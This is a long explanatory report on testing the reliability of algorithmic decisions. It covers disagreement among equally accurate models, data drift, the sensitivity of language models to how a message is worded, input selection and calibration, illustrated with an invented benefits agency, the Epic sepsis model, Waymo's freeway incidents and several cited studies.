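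A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so testing an answer once is not enough. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises existing tests for overlooking this, and warns that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse. Suppose the agency uses a language model that recommends investigating a claim and gives a missing March payslip as the reason. An assessor could submit the unchanged file 20 times, then 20 times with the payslip added and 20 times with an irrelevant document added instead. If the model recommends investigation 14 times for the unchanged file, 4 times with the payslip and 13 times with the irrelevant document, the payslip clearly matters. The claimant's postcode may also matter without appearing in any stated reason, so the assessor should repeat the test with a different postcode.

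## Testing whether an equally accurate model would decide differently

An assessor can find out why a model flagged a claim but still not know whether an equally accurate model would have flagged it too. Equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, which is called predictive multiplicity. An agency can measure it by training several versions of its model and comparing which claims they flag.

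### How the same accuracy can fall on different people

The invented benefits agency's model gets 600 of 10,000 claims wrong (450 needless investigations and 150 missed overpayments). Suppose a second model also flags 800 claims and is right about 350 of them. If the two models get the same 600 claims wrong, they agree on every claim. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on 1,200 claims and share only 200 of their 800 flags. Both models are 94% accurate in either case, so accuracy doesn't show how much they disagree.

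Which claimants a model gets wrong depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with them. The builder picks a sample of old files, decides what to do with blank fields and sets how complicated the model may become. Training also usually starts from random numbers, which are determined by a setting called the seed. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) stress in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that this is not the developer's fault. As long as a model makes errors, another model could in principle make them about different people.

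### Retraining the model and counting disagreements

Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend a simple test that works for any type of model. The agency could run it as follows:

1. Decide how well a model must perform to count as an equal of the current one.
2. Train many models, varying the seeds, the settings and the old files. One way to vary the files is bootstrapping, which means drawing a new training set at random from the old one, so that some files appear more than once and others not at all.
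3. Test every model on the same set of claims, kept out of training, and discard those that perform too badly.
4. Give each claim to all the remaining models and count how many flag it.

In their main experiments, Frohnapfel and colleagues kept models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best one. This generous allowance probably increased the disagreement they found. For the benefits agency, accuracy is the wrong test in the first step, because a model that flags nobody would qualify. The agency should instead require each model to flag 800 claims and be right about at least, say, 335 of them, which allows for a shortfall of 15 that chance alone could easily explain.

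Varying the training data matters more than training a huge number of models. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half the cases had random labels, so a representative sample of models should have split evenly on those cases. When they trained 10,000 models on one fixed dataset, the models agreed far too often. Just 200 models trained on bootstrapped samples of the data came much closer to an even split. A supplier that changes only the random seed may therefore understate how often equally accurate models disagree.

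They also compared retraining with an exhaustive search on the COMPAS data about American defendants. The search found over two million simple decision trees with similar performance, and for 52% of the people in the data, at least one tree predicted differently from the others. Retraining 500 models revealed such disagreement for 48%. Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a large neural network, so it is less certain how much disagreement retraining misses there.

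Two measures summarise the count for each case. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, define self-consistency as the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a case. If *a* of *n* models say yes and *b* say no, the estimate is

Self-consistency = 1 − 2ab / (n(n − 1))

The fraction is the share of pairs of models that disagree. Frohnapfel and colleagues use the conflict ratio, which is the share of models in the minority:

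Conflict ratio = min(a, b) / n

| Split among ten models | Self-consistency | Conflict ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 0.80 | 0.1 |
| 8–2 | 0.64 | 0.2 |
| 7–3 | 0.53 | 0.3 |
| 5–5 | 0.44 | 0.5 |

The conflict ratio is easier to interpret than self-consistency. Self-consistency can't fall much below 0.5, so a value of 0.53 may look like moderate agreement when it is close to the minimum.

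Frohnapfel and colleagues define the δ-ambiguity of a set of cases as the share with a conflict ratio above a chosen level, δ. Suppose the agency has ten models that each flag 800 claims. All ten flag the same 500 claims, five flag each of another 400, and only one flags each of a further 1,000. The ambiguity is 14% when δ is 0, because the models disagree about 1,400 of the 10,000 claims. It is 4% when δ is 0.2, because only the 400 claims on which the models split evenly count.

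The average self-consistency in this example is high, at 96%, mainly because all ten models leave the same 8,100 claims unflagged. But each model flags 800 claims, and on average 300 of those are claims that at least half of the models would not flag. An agency that looks for something rare should therefore report disagreement among the flagged claims separately.

Neither measure shows whether a prediction is correct. Models trained on the same mislabelled files can all be wrong about the same claim, so retraining can't replace the audit of old claims. Models can also disagree about a flag when their estimates of the risk are almost the same, for example if the agency flags claims above a score of 30% and two models give a claim 29% and 31%.

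### How much real models disagree

Cooper and colleagues found that models trained on the COMPAS data often disagreed about the same person. They trained 100 simple models on different samples of the data and compared their predictions for two people. All 100 models predicted that the first would reoffend, but they split evenly over the second. They then trained 101 random forests. About half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. Nearly a quarter had a self-consistency of about 0.5, which means that the models split almost evenly and the prediction depended on which one was used.

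The problem was milder in an older dataset about income, where most cases had a self-consistency above 0.9. The disputed cases there were also much harder to predict. When Cooper and colleagues let a group of models vote and withheld any prediction with a self-consistency below 0.75, the error rate was 8% on the cases the group decided and would have been close to 40% on the rest.

They also found that error rates for different groups varied widely from model to model. When they combined many models, most gaps between groups became small. A fairness test on a single model may therefore partly reflect chance in its training, so the agency should repeat its group comparisons on every model it keeps.

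Results vary more widely for medical images. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 neural networks on five kinds of image, including chest x-rays and pictures of blood cells. Within each set of 50 networks, only the random starting values of the last layer differed. The share of images on which the networks disagreed ranged from 1.2% for blood cell images to half for breast ultrasounds. These figures count an image as disputed if even one of the 50 networks classified it differently, and the test set had only 156 ultrasounds.

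Whether these networks were "equally valid" depends on the statistical test. Lockfisch and colleagues first compared each network's overall accuracy with that of the best one, allowing for chance, and could tell only two networks apart from the best. This test was easy to pass because the test sets were small. For one type of network on breast ultrasounds, accuracy varied by up to 16 percentage points. They found many more differences with a stricter test, which compares two networks image by image. For one type of network on abdominal scans, only 12% of the alternatives were indistinguishable from the best under the stricter test. An agency may be able to rule out some rival models by testing them on more cases.

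Improving accuracy can also reduce disagreement between models. On retinal scans, a larger network raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by about 10 percentage points. On chest x-rays, switching to the larger network didn't improve accuracy, but it changed about 5% of the images from unanimous to disputed or the reverse. The networks also consistently gave the same wrong answer on some chest x-rays, and comparing them can't reveal those errors.

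The most encouraging evidence comes from Catalonia, where prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used records of 17,542 releases to build 78 alternative models, each a short points system, with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. They tested the models on the 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two models picked at random agreed about 91% of the people, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70%.

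Singh and Castillo also prove how bad the disagreement could have been. For a large set of models with an average error rate of *e*, average agreement can't fall below roughly

1 − 2e(1 − e)

Models that are 65% accurate, about as accurate as those the researchers started their search with, could agree as little as 54% of the time. The 78 models agreed far more often because they mostly erred about the same people. The models disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the threshold, even though the points they gave for particular facts varied widely.

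This is consistent with the COMPAS result. The same rules constrained all the Catalan models, such as never lowering a person's estimated risk because of an unfavourable fact, and Singh and Castillo think these rules may have reduced the disagreement. All 78 models were also of one simple type. An agency can't assume its own models will agree as often, but it can try adding sensible rules of this kind and repeating the count.

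### Using a disagreement to correct a model

When two models give very different probabilities for the same cases, at least one of them is wrong, and past outcomes can help show which. Suppose one model gives 200 claims an average risk of 60% and another gives them 30%. If 112 of the claims (56%) contained an overpayment, the second model's scores are much too low for this group, and the agency can raise them. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tested a procedure by Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein that repeats this step until large disagreements are rare. Each correction reduces the average squared error of the model it changes. On five well-known datasets, pairs of models quickly came to make almost identical predictions.

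This weakens the claim that nobody has grounds to choose between equally accurate models. But the procedure needs reliable data on the outcomes of the disputed claims, including those that nobody flagged. It also corrects only group averages, so the 200 claimants may still have very different risks. If two reconciled models give a claim 29% and 31%, a 30% threshold will still lead to different decisions.

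### Reporting performance for individuals

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act already gives providers a reason to measure this. The Act requires the technical documentation of a high-risk system to include its accuracy "for specific persons" as well as overall. They reason that a model can't perform reliably for someone if equally accurate models make different predictions about them. They suggest that providers give deployers a tool that calculates the conflict ratio for each new case, and that people review cases where the ratio is high.

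The legal argument has a weak point, because the Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons" and a provider could reply that error rates for groups are enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues accept that their advice to deployers goes beyond current duties. The practical suggestion is sound whether or not the law requires it, since a provider that has already trained the alternative models can easily store a few of them.

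### When an arbitrary decision wrongs someone

Measuring arbitrariness doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision is not a moral problem in itself, except in special circumstances. On this view, if a job applicant loses an interview because an employer happened to use one of several equally accurate models, the employer has not wronged her merely by choosing arbitrarily.

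Creel and Hellman think the serious problem is an arbitrary judgment repeated across many organisations. If these organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, the judgment can shut a person out of a broad range of opportunities. Suppose 30% of equally good hiring models would reject a certain applicant. If five employers each pick a model independently at random, the chance that all five reject her is about 0.2%, but if they all use the same randomly picked model, it is 30%. Making every employer adopt one standard model could therefore leave her worse off, because she would lose the chance that a different model accepts her.

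A benefits agency seems close to the case that worries Creel and Hellman, even if no other organisation uses its model, because a claimant can't take her claim elsewhere. If her circumstances and the agency's model stay the same, the agency may investigate her every year and never investigate an equally risky neighbour.

Others think arbitrariness can matter even in a single decision. Lockfisch and colleagues accept that it may be harmless unless some right makes it matter, but they argue that patients have a right to consistent treatment based on evidence and a right to informed consent, which they can't give if the reasons for a treatment change with the choice of model. The researchers leave the extent of these rights to ethicists and lawyers.

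Frohnapfel and colleagues go further and say that models which disagree widely about a person can't make a meaningful decision about her. That seems too strong in the agency's case. A claim the models disagree about may still have a 30% risk of an overpayment, six times the average, which is a reason to check it. But the agency has no reason to check this claim instead of another that is just as risky. The claimant therefore has a stronger complaint when the check is burdensome than when the agency only asks for a payslip.

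Singh and Castillo propose that the institution should bear the consequences of doubt when a decision is punitive. Following the legal principle that doubt favours the defendant, they give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. In their test, this method wrongly rated 28% of non-reoffenders as likely to reoffend, compared with an average of 43% for ten ordinary models. But the share of reoffenders missed rose from 17% to 31%.

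Overall accuracy rose from 65% to 71%, though part of this gain may be specific to this data. About 55% of the people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29% of those in the test data, so the models probably overstated the risk. Choosing the lowest score would partly correct for this. If the benefits agency adopted the same policy, it would investigate only the 500 claims that all ten models flag, and it would miss more overpayments.

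### Whether the choice of model reaches the final decision

An arbitrary score may do little harm if officials decide for themselves. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this in a real admissions round at a highly selective American university. The university had stopped requiring standardised test scores during the pandemic and was receiving more applications. It introduced a model that used past decisions to predict each applicant's chance of admission. Admissions officers saw the prediction as a score from 1 to 10, which they could use to decide which files to read first or to notice applicants they might have overlooked. The score did not automatically admit or reject anyone.

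The researchers built two models in the same way, but trained one on applications from 2020–21 and the other on applications from both 2019–20 and 2020–21. In a validation test, the first model ranked an admitted applicant above a rejected one 86.9% of the time, and the second did so 87.8% of the time. Yet the models gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the officers would see, and the officers didn't know which model had produced it. This let the researchers test the effect of a lower score without giving anyone a score from a model they knew to be worse.

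The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants. Among these, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score was shown and 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown. The difference was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so chance could easily explain it (p = 0.21). The effect didn't grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened. Showing the higher score also didn't help on average among the 3,561 of these applicants who had a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

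The result is good evidence that these officers did not simply follow the score, but it doesn't show that the score had no effect. The data are compatible with an increase in the admission rate of about one percentage point, which is about a quarter of the rate for disputed applicants. With an effect that large, about 75 of the roughly 7,150 applicants shown with their lower score would have lost a place because of it. The best estimate implies about 30.

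Lee and colleagues can't tell why the effect was small. The officers may have given the score little weight, in which case it also did little to improve their decisions. Or they may have taken it seriously but ignored modest differences. The two models were trained on data from different years, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of chance in the training sample. It also compared one score with another, so it can't show whether having a score at all changed who got in, or whether either model was fair.

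The finding may not apply where officials have less time, less experience or less freedom to disagree. Stevenson and Doleac, whom Lee and colleagues cite, found that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores, though the judges also used their own discretion. In the benefits agency, the model influences the case earlier, because its flag starts the investigation. Even if the investigator then ignores the score and correctly finds no overpayment, the claimant has already gone through an investigation that an equally accurate model might not have triggered.

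## Checking the inputs and the conditions of use

Most of the tests described so far use old files. An agency could pass all of them and still decide badly, because the claims it receives today may differ from those in its archive. Four things can vary, and a check for one can miss the others.

| What varies | Example in the benefits agency | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The quality of one input | A claimant guesses her monthly earnings | Score the claim across the range of plausible figures |
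| The mix of cases | Overpayments become rarer | Investigate a random sample of claims |
| The relation between inputs and outcome | A gap in earnings used to suggest a mistake, but a new rule makes gaps normal | Compare recent outcomes with the scores |
| Wording and format | Two claimants state the same facts, one of them with spelling mistakes | Rewrite a letter and see whether the advice changes |

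These checks compare today's claims with the limits within which the provider tested the model, so the provider should first state those limits. Kläs describes such limits by time, place and subject, for example all valid traffic signs in Germany as seen from passenger cars in 2016. The agency's version might be "claims made on the 2025 online form, under the 2025 earnings rules, by people with at most two employers". A simple program can then withhold the score if a claimant has three employers, and warn staff when the rules change.

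### Poor or unfamiliar information about one claim

A score often doesn't show that the information behind it is poor. Kläs explains that knowing a picture has low resolution doesn't help a program decide which traffic sign it shows, so many training methods discard that fact, although it is useful for judging how far to trust the answer. One remedy is a separate model for the uncertainty. For a benefits claim, the equivalent facts include how old the earnings figure is and whether it came from a payslip or from memory. The agency should keep these facts even if they don't improve the score.

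If staff know roughly how large an error could be, they can test whether it would change the decision. Suppose a claimant says she earned between £800 and £1,000 last month, and the agency flags claims that score above 30%. A program can score her claim at 100 different figures across that range. If every score is below 30%, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If 40 of the scores are above 30%, the flag depends on her exact earnings, and staff should ask for the payslip before they decide. Kläs calls this forward uncertainty propagation. It suits forms with numerical fields better than photographs or letters, and it requires a sensible estimate of how wrong each figure might be.

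Blank fields are harder to handle because many models can't score a claim until something fills the gap. The usual remedy is to estimate the missing value from the other fields. Gruber and colleagues warn that this can mislead when the blank itself is related to the outcome. If people tend to leave the earnings field empty because their pay has changed, an estimate based on those who filled it in will probably be wrong for those who didn't. Linking two databases also creates blanks, for instance when an employer has misspelt a claimant's name and the payroll record doesn't match. Investigators should at least be able to see which values are estimates.

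Range checks and stated limits catch only the problems that somebody anticipated. Other software measures how much a new case differs from the training cases and gives a warning when the difference exceeds a set level. It might flag a 19-year-old claimant with four employers, even if the archive has many 19-year-olds and many people with four employers. In *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried two such methods and two measures of uncertainty on four systems, for driving, object tracking, speech recognition and dialogue. They corrupted the inputs in common ways and found that the methods could detect the change. Simple rules that combined the warnings and rejected doubtful cases improved performance on corrupted data by up to 38%.

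That was the best result rather than a typical one, and someone still has to handle the rejected cases. Wang and colleagues also found that warnings from some parts of a system had little connection with errors in the final output. An input can look ordinary and still lead to a wrong answer.

### When overpayments become rarer

A change in the mix of cases can make flags much less reliable even if every claim looks familiar. The invented agency's model flags 70% of overpaid claims (350 of 500) and 4.7% of correct ones (450 of 9,500). Suppose the share of claims with an overpayment falls from 5% to 2%, and those two rates stay the same. The model would then flag 140 of 200 overpaid claims and about 464 of 9,800 correct ones. Of its roughly 604 flags, 23% would be right, compared with 44% before.

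In general,

Share of flags that are right = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of claims with an overpayment, s is the share of those claims that the model flags, and f is the share of correct claims that it flags.

| Claims with an overpayment | Flags per 10,000 claims | Right flags | Share of flags that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,126 | 700 | 62% | 92.7% |
| 5% | 800 | 350 | 44% | 94.0% |
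| 2% | 604 | 140 | 23% | 94.8% |
| 1% | 539 | 70 | 13% | 95.0% |

Accuracy rises even as the flags get worse, because there are now more correct claims, and the model gets most of those right. A manager who watched only accuracy would think the model had improved.

If only the mix has changed, the agency can correct calibrated scores without retraining the model. It converts each score to odds, multiplies them by the new odds of an overpayment divided by the old odds, and converts the result back to a probability. The odds have fallen from 5:95 to 2:98, so the multiplier is about 0.39. A claim that used to score 70% should now score 47.5%.

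But this assumes that overpaid claims still look the way they used to, and they may not. Suppose employers began sending wage figures straight to the agency, which prevented 300 overpayments that the model would have caught. The model then flags only 50 of the remaining 200, along with the same 464 or so correct claims. About 10% of its flags are right, which no formula based on the old error rates would predict.

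The agency therefore has to check actual claims for overpayments. A random sample of 500 would contain about 25 if the rate were still 5%, and about 10 if it had fallen to 2%, so the agency would rarely mistake one rate for the other by chance. The number of flags is an early sign that is easier to check. In the original example, it drops by a quarter before anyone has finished an investigation, although the drop alone doesn't show what caused it.

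### When the same inputs come to mean something else

A score can become wrong even when every recorded input stays the same. In the group of claims that the agency's model scores at 10%, the share of claimants with late-reporting employers might rise from a fifth to two fifths. The group's true risk would then rise to 18% (two fifths of 42% plus three fifths of 2%). Because the files would look the same as before, the model would still give 10%, and software that searches for unfamiliar inputs would not detect the change.

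Gruber and colleagues make the general point that the relation a model learns between recorded inputs and an outcome is an average over unrecorded factors. The relation carries over to a new time or place if, among people with the same recorded inputs, those factors are as common as they were in the training data and have the same effect. In principle, one could record every factor that affects the outcome, but they accept that people rarely know all of them and would struggle to measure them.

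The inputs can also change without harm. If more young people claim, but a young person's claim carries the same risk as before, the scores are still right. A monitoring program that compares only the inputs will therefore give some false alarms and miss some real changes.

Comparing scores with outcomes is the more direct check, but outcomes arrive late. The agency flags about 67 claims a month. If the share of correct flags fell from 44% to 23%, the drop would probably be obvious from a month or two of finished investigations. A fall from 44% to 40% would take around nine months to distinguish from chance. Counting correct flags also can't reveal a rise in missed overpayments, which is another reason to investigate some claims at random.

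Kläs considers such drift unavoidable in the long run wherever the outcome doesn't depend solely on stable physical laws. An organisation can respond once monitoring detects it, or prepare for it by retraining regularly or combining models trained on data from different periods. An agency with slow investigations has good reason not to rely on detection alone.

A model can perform worse when it is moved to a new place, just as it can over time. Epic, an American supplier of hospital record systems, built a widely used model to warn staff about patients likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Epic had reported that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it between 76% and 83% of the time. In Michigan the figure was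 63%, while guessing would give 50%.

At the alert level that Wong and colleagues examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. Alerts are most useful for patients with sepsis whom doctors have failed to give antibiotics in time, and the model flagged only 183 such patients out of the 2,552 with sepsis.

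A test at one hospital can't show whether the cause was different patients, different record-keeping or a different definition of sepsis. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model, including its definition of when sepsis begins, and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. A benefits agency that buys a model built elsewhere can take a similar precaution. It can score its own claims for a few months without showing anyone the scores, then compare the scores with what investigators found.

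### Good averages and failures in rare conditions

Even a large and favourable record can leave out the conditions in which a system fails. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles by the end of June 2026, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%.

In November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three of the cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*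 that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

The ban is consistent with the 82% figure. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that a recall filing listed 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury, so a count of injury crashes would exclude them all. The human benchmarks also come from different roads, since Waymo describes them as figures for surface streets. The average is therefore poor evidence about driving in closed freeway lanes, though it is good evidence about city driving.

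An independent study also found that Waymo's cars had a lower crash rate overall, with exceptions. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 that were serious enough to report to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. But in Austin, where Waymo was still testing and had driven relatively little, its rate was slightly higher than the human one. A larger share of Waymo's crashes also happened in the dark, even though its sensors don't all depend on visible light. Half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so the two groups evidently drove on different kinds of road.

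CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the freeway failures recurred after similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and corrective action. Waymo also recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. Before lifting the ban, the DMV now wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, which is a more useful condition than another million miles of ordinary driving.

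A benefits agency also has to handle unusual cases, such as claims from people who have lost their papers in a flood. It may never receive enough of these to calculate an error rate, but it can write a few dozen realistic examples, run them through the system, and have an experienced official review the results. It should also count near misses, such as a wrong suspension that staff happened to cancel in time.

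### The same facts in different words

A system that reads free text can react to how a person writes as well as what she reports. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested this with four language models, including GPT-4, and about 200 patient messages. They rewrote each message in nine ways that should not have affected the medical advice. Some versions had typing errors, extra spaces or only capital letters. Others sounded more anxious or more dramatic, or changed or removed the patient's gender. They then checked whether each answer recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician, or having a test or referral.

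Gourabathina and colleagues measured how much more often models changed their advice when a message was altered than when it was repeated unchanged. Advice about managing at home changed about 7 percentage points more often on average, with increases of about 13 points for dramatic language and about 6 for extra spaces. The models also became about 4 points more likely to wrongly tell a patient to stay at home. With extra spaces, they made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

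Overall accuracy on these messages hardly changed, so an assessor who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. The results for typing errors and spacing are the most convincing, because a simple program made those changes and was unlikely to alter the medical facts. A small language model wrote the versions that changed tone or gender. It also classified the answers, which may have added errors.

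*Sense and Sensitivity*, a follow-up study by Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), compared five models with ten physicians, none of whom saw two versions of the same case. The majority view of three physicians on the original version counted as the right answer. GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original cases, and the physicians averaged 90.5%. But GPT-4o's score fell by about 10 points when the patient's language became more colourful.

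The new wording may have changed the medical picture, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only cases in which the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average, and two other models lost 13 and 14 points. The physicians' accuracy changed by less than one point, but partly because of how the researchers chose the cases. The better evidence is that the models changed their advice when most physicians did not.

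The two studies found effects in different directions. In the 2025 study, rewriting a message tended to make the models recommend less care. In the 2026 study, the models recommended more unnecessary care than physicians did, and rewriting often increased the amount. The earlier study expressly makes no claim that a given change will push advice in a particular direction. An agency therefore can't fix the problem with a standard correction for, say, badly spelt letters.

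Supplying the evidence along with the question doesn't remove the effect either. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same summaries of clinical trials and asked whether a treatment works, or whether it does *not* work. Answers to the two forms of the question pointed to the same conclusion 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the positive question was asked twice. The gap was larger in longer conversations in which the patient kept pressing one view. Using technical or plain language didn't significantly change the gap.

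The 4-point gap is small compared with the 24% disagreement between answers to the same question. Some of that disagreement may come from the language model that Yun and colleagues used to classify the answers. All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent, so the figures cannot replace testing the version an organisation uses.

Suppose the benefits agency uses a language model to read claimants' letters and recommend which claims to check. An assessor could take 200 letters and submit each one twice unchanged, then once more with typing errors added. If the recommendation changes for 12 letters on repetition and for 30 with the errors, the errors account for about 18 changes, or 9% of letters. She should then see which way the recommendations moved. If most of them moved towards a check, people who write poor English face more checks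 because of it. A program can safely remove stray spaces before the model reads a letter, but not expressions of anxiety, which may be a sign that something is wrong.

### Deciding which facts the system should have

Some of these errors would not happen if the system had one more fact. AutoSpies describes a Waymo crash in May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when an officer told it to. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle. Moving off may have looked reasonable given only what its sensors showed at that moment.

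Lundgren's machine with a perfect moral theory can reason correctly and still go wrong in two ways if it lacks a relevant input. Suppose three facts can matter to a decision, A, B and C, but the machine receives only A and B. If two situations differ only in C, the machine will wrongly treat them alike. If they differ in all three, but the difference in C makes them morally equivalent, it will wrongly treat them differently.

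The obvious remedy is to add C, but that may have serious drawbacks. In Lundgren's deliberately far-fetched example, a car has to identify whether a pedestrian is a grandmother. It could go by whether its camera shows an old woman, but some old women have no grandchildren and some grandmothers are young. Face recognition linked to a population database would be much more accurate, but it would also make every car part of a surveillance system.

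Adding inputs has drawbacks besides the risk to privacy. The equipment and processing cost money. Lundgren suggests, as a rule of thumb, that extra inputs make a model more complicated and so harder to understand. They also take time to process, so a machine that must decide within a set time may do worse with more information. A designer cannot avoid the privacy problem by using only harmless-looking data. Lundgren cites research that predicted people's politics and sexuality from the pages they had "liked" on Facebook.

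He calls this the input-selection problem, and argues that three questions need answering together: which inputs a good decision needs, how much uncertainty is acceptable, and what burdens are justified to reduce it. People need to know what it would take to reach a level of uncertainty before they can set it as acceptable, and how much uncertainty an intrusion would remove before they can judge whether it is worthwhile. In his procedure, they start with the goal, list the technical options, work out the burdens each would impose, and ask what degree of certainty would justify those burdens. If decisions are urgent, they must also compare the effects of any delay. He expects people to go back and forth between these steps.

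The late-reporting employers show how this might work. Suppose 1,000 claims fall in the group that scores 10%, and the agency can investigate only 200 of them. Without knowing which employers report late, it would choose at random, find about 20 overpayments and needlessly investigate 180 people. If it knew, it could choose the 200 claimants with late-reporting employers, find about 84 overpayments and needlessly investigate 116 people. It would have to record every employer's reporting habits, which seems a modest intrusion. With access to all 1,000 claimants' bank accounts, the agency might find most of the remaining 16 overpayments, but it would also see what they all buy, and waiting for the banks to reply could delay payments that people need this week.

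Lundgren's procedure gives no rule for weighing 16 overpayments against 1,000 people's privacy, and two careful officials could disagree. But it makes them compare actual options. His examples mostly concern inputs that a machine collects about everyone it encounters. An agency can instead ask for a fact only when the answer could change the decision. If a claim would stay below the threshold whatever the employer said, the agency doesn't need to contact the employer.

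## Estimating the uncertainty of a single decision and testing the estimate

Whether another fact could change a decision depends partly on how far staff can trust the current score. Suppose the invented benefits agency flags claims that score above 30%, and one claim scores 25%. The agency can reasonably leave that claim unflagged if claims with that score carry a risk of about 25%, but not if such scores are often 20 points too low. Several methods estimate this uncertainty for each case, but they all produce a figure even when it is wrong, so the agency has to test the estimates.

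### Measuring and correcting the scores

The usual test sorts past cases into bins of similar scores and compares the average score in each bin with what happened. Averaging the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins, gives the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − observed rate in bin b|

Here N is the number of cases and n_b is the number in bin b. Suppose the agency tests its model on 1,000 investigated claims. The model scored 800 of them at 2%, and 2% of these contained an overpayment. It scored the other 200 at 50%, but 30% of these contained one. The error is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04.

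The model overstates the risk by 20 points for the 200 claims that the agency is most likely to act on, which the four-point figure obscures. If the agency investigates every claim that scores above 40%, it will investigate all 200 only because of this overstatement. A tester should therefore report the gap in each bin, especially near the threshold, along with the number of cases. With 200 claims, chance could move the observed 30% by about 6 points either way, but with only 20 it could move it by about 20 points, so chance alone might explain the gap.

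Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a useless model can also get a perfect result on this test. Since 76 of the 1,000 claims contained an overpayment, a model that scored every claim at 7.6% would have an ECE of zero. The Brier score avoids this problem by averaging the squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The agency's model gets 0.066 and the useless one 0.070. Replacing the 50% scores from the agency's model with 30% would improve its result to 0.058. Brier scores are comparable only on the same cases, because rarer outcomes can produce lower scores even for a useless model. In the agency's full caseload, where 5% of claims contain an overpayment, scoring every claim at 5% would give 0.0475.

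Replacing scores in this way is called recalibration. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods for it. A common one, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, a temperature of 2 turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, so a score of 90% becomes 75% and a score of 10% becomes 25%. Developers choose the temperature that best fits a set of cases kept out of training. They don't need many cases to set a single constant, but it can only move scores towards 50% or away from it. It can't correct the agency's 200 faulty scores, because a score of 50% stays at 50% at any temperature.

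Isotonic regression is more flexible than temperature scaling. It replaces scores with the rates observed among past cases, while never letting a higher score end up below a lower one. It would leave the agency's 2% scores unchanged and change the 50% scores to 30%. It needs more past cases because it has to fit a whole curve.

Neither method can distinguish between two claims that start with the same score. As with the late-reporting employers, a recalibrated score can be right on average but too low for some claimants and too high for others, even when the ECE for the whole sample is zero. Calculating the ECE separately for each group would show the difference, provided the agency records which group each claimant belongs to.

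### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

An ensemble, which combines several separately trained models, gives some idea of how much a score would change if the model had learned slightly differently, which a single score does not show. The average of the models' scores is the prediction, and their disagreement is the rough measure of missing knowledge discussed earlier.

An ensemble of five models costs about five times as much to train and run as a single model. Larger ensembles may not be worth the money, since Ovadia and colleagues tested ensembles of up to 50 models and found that five gave most of the benefit.

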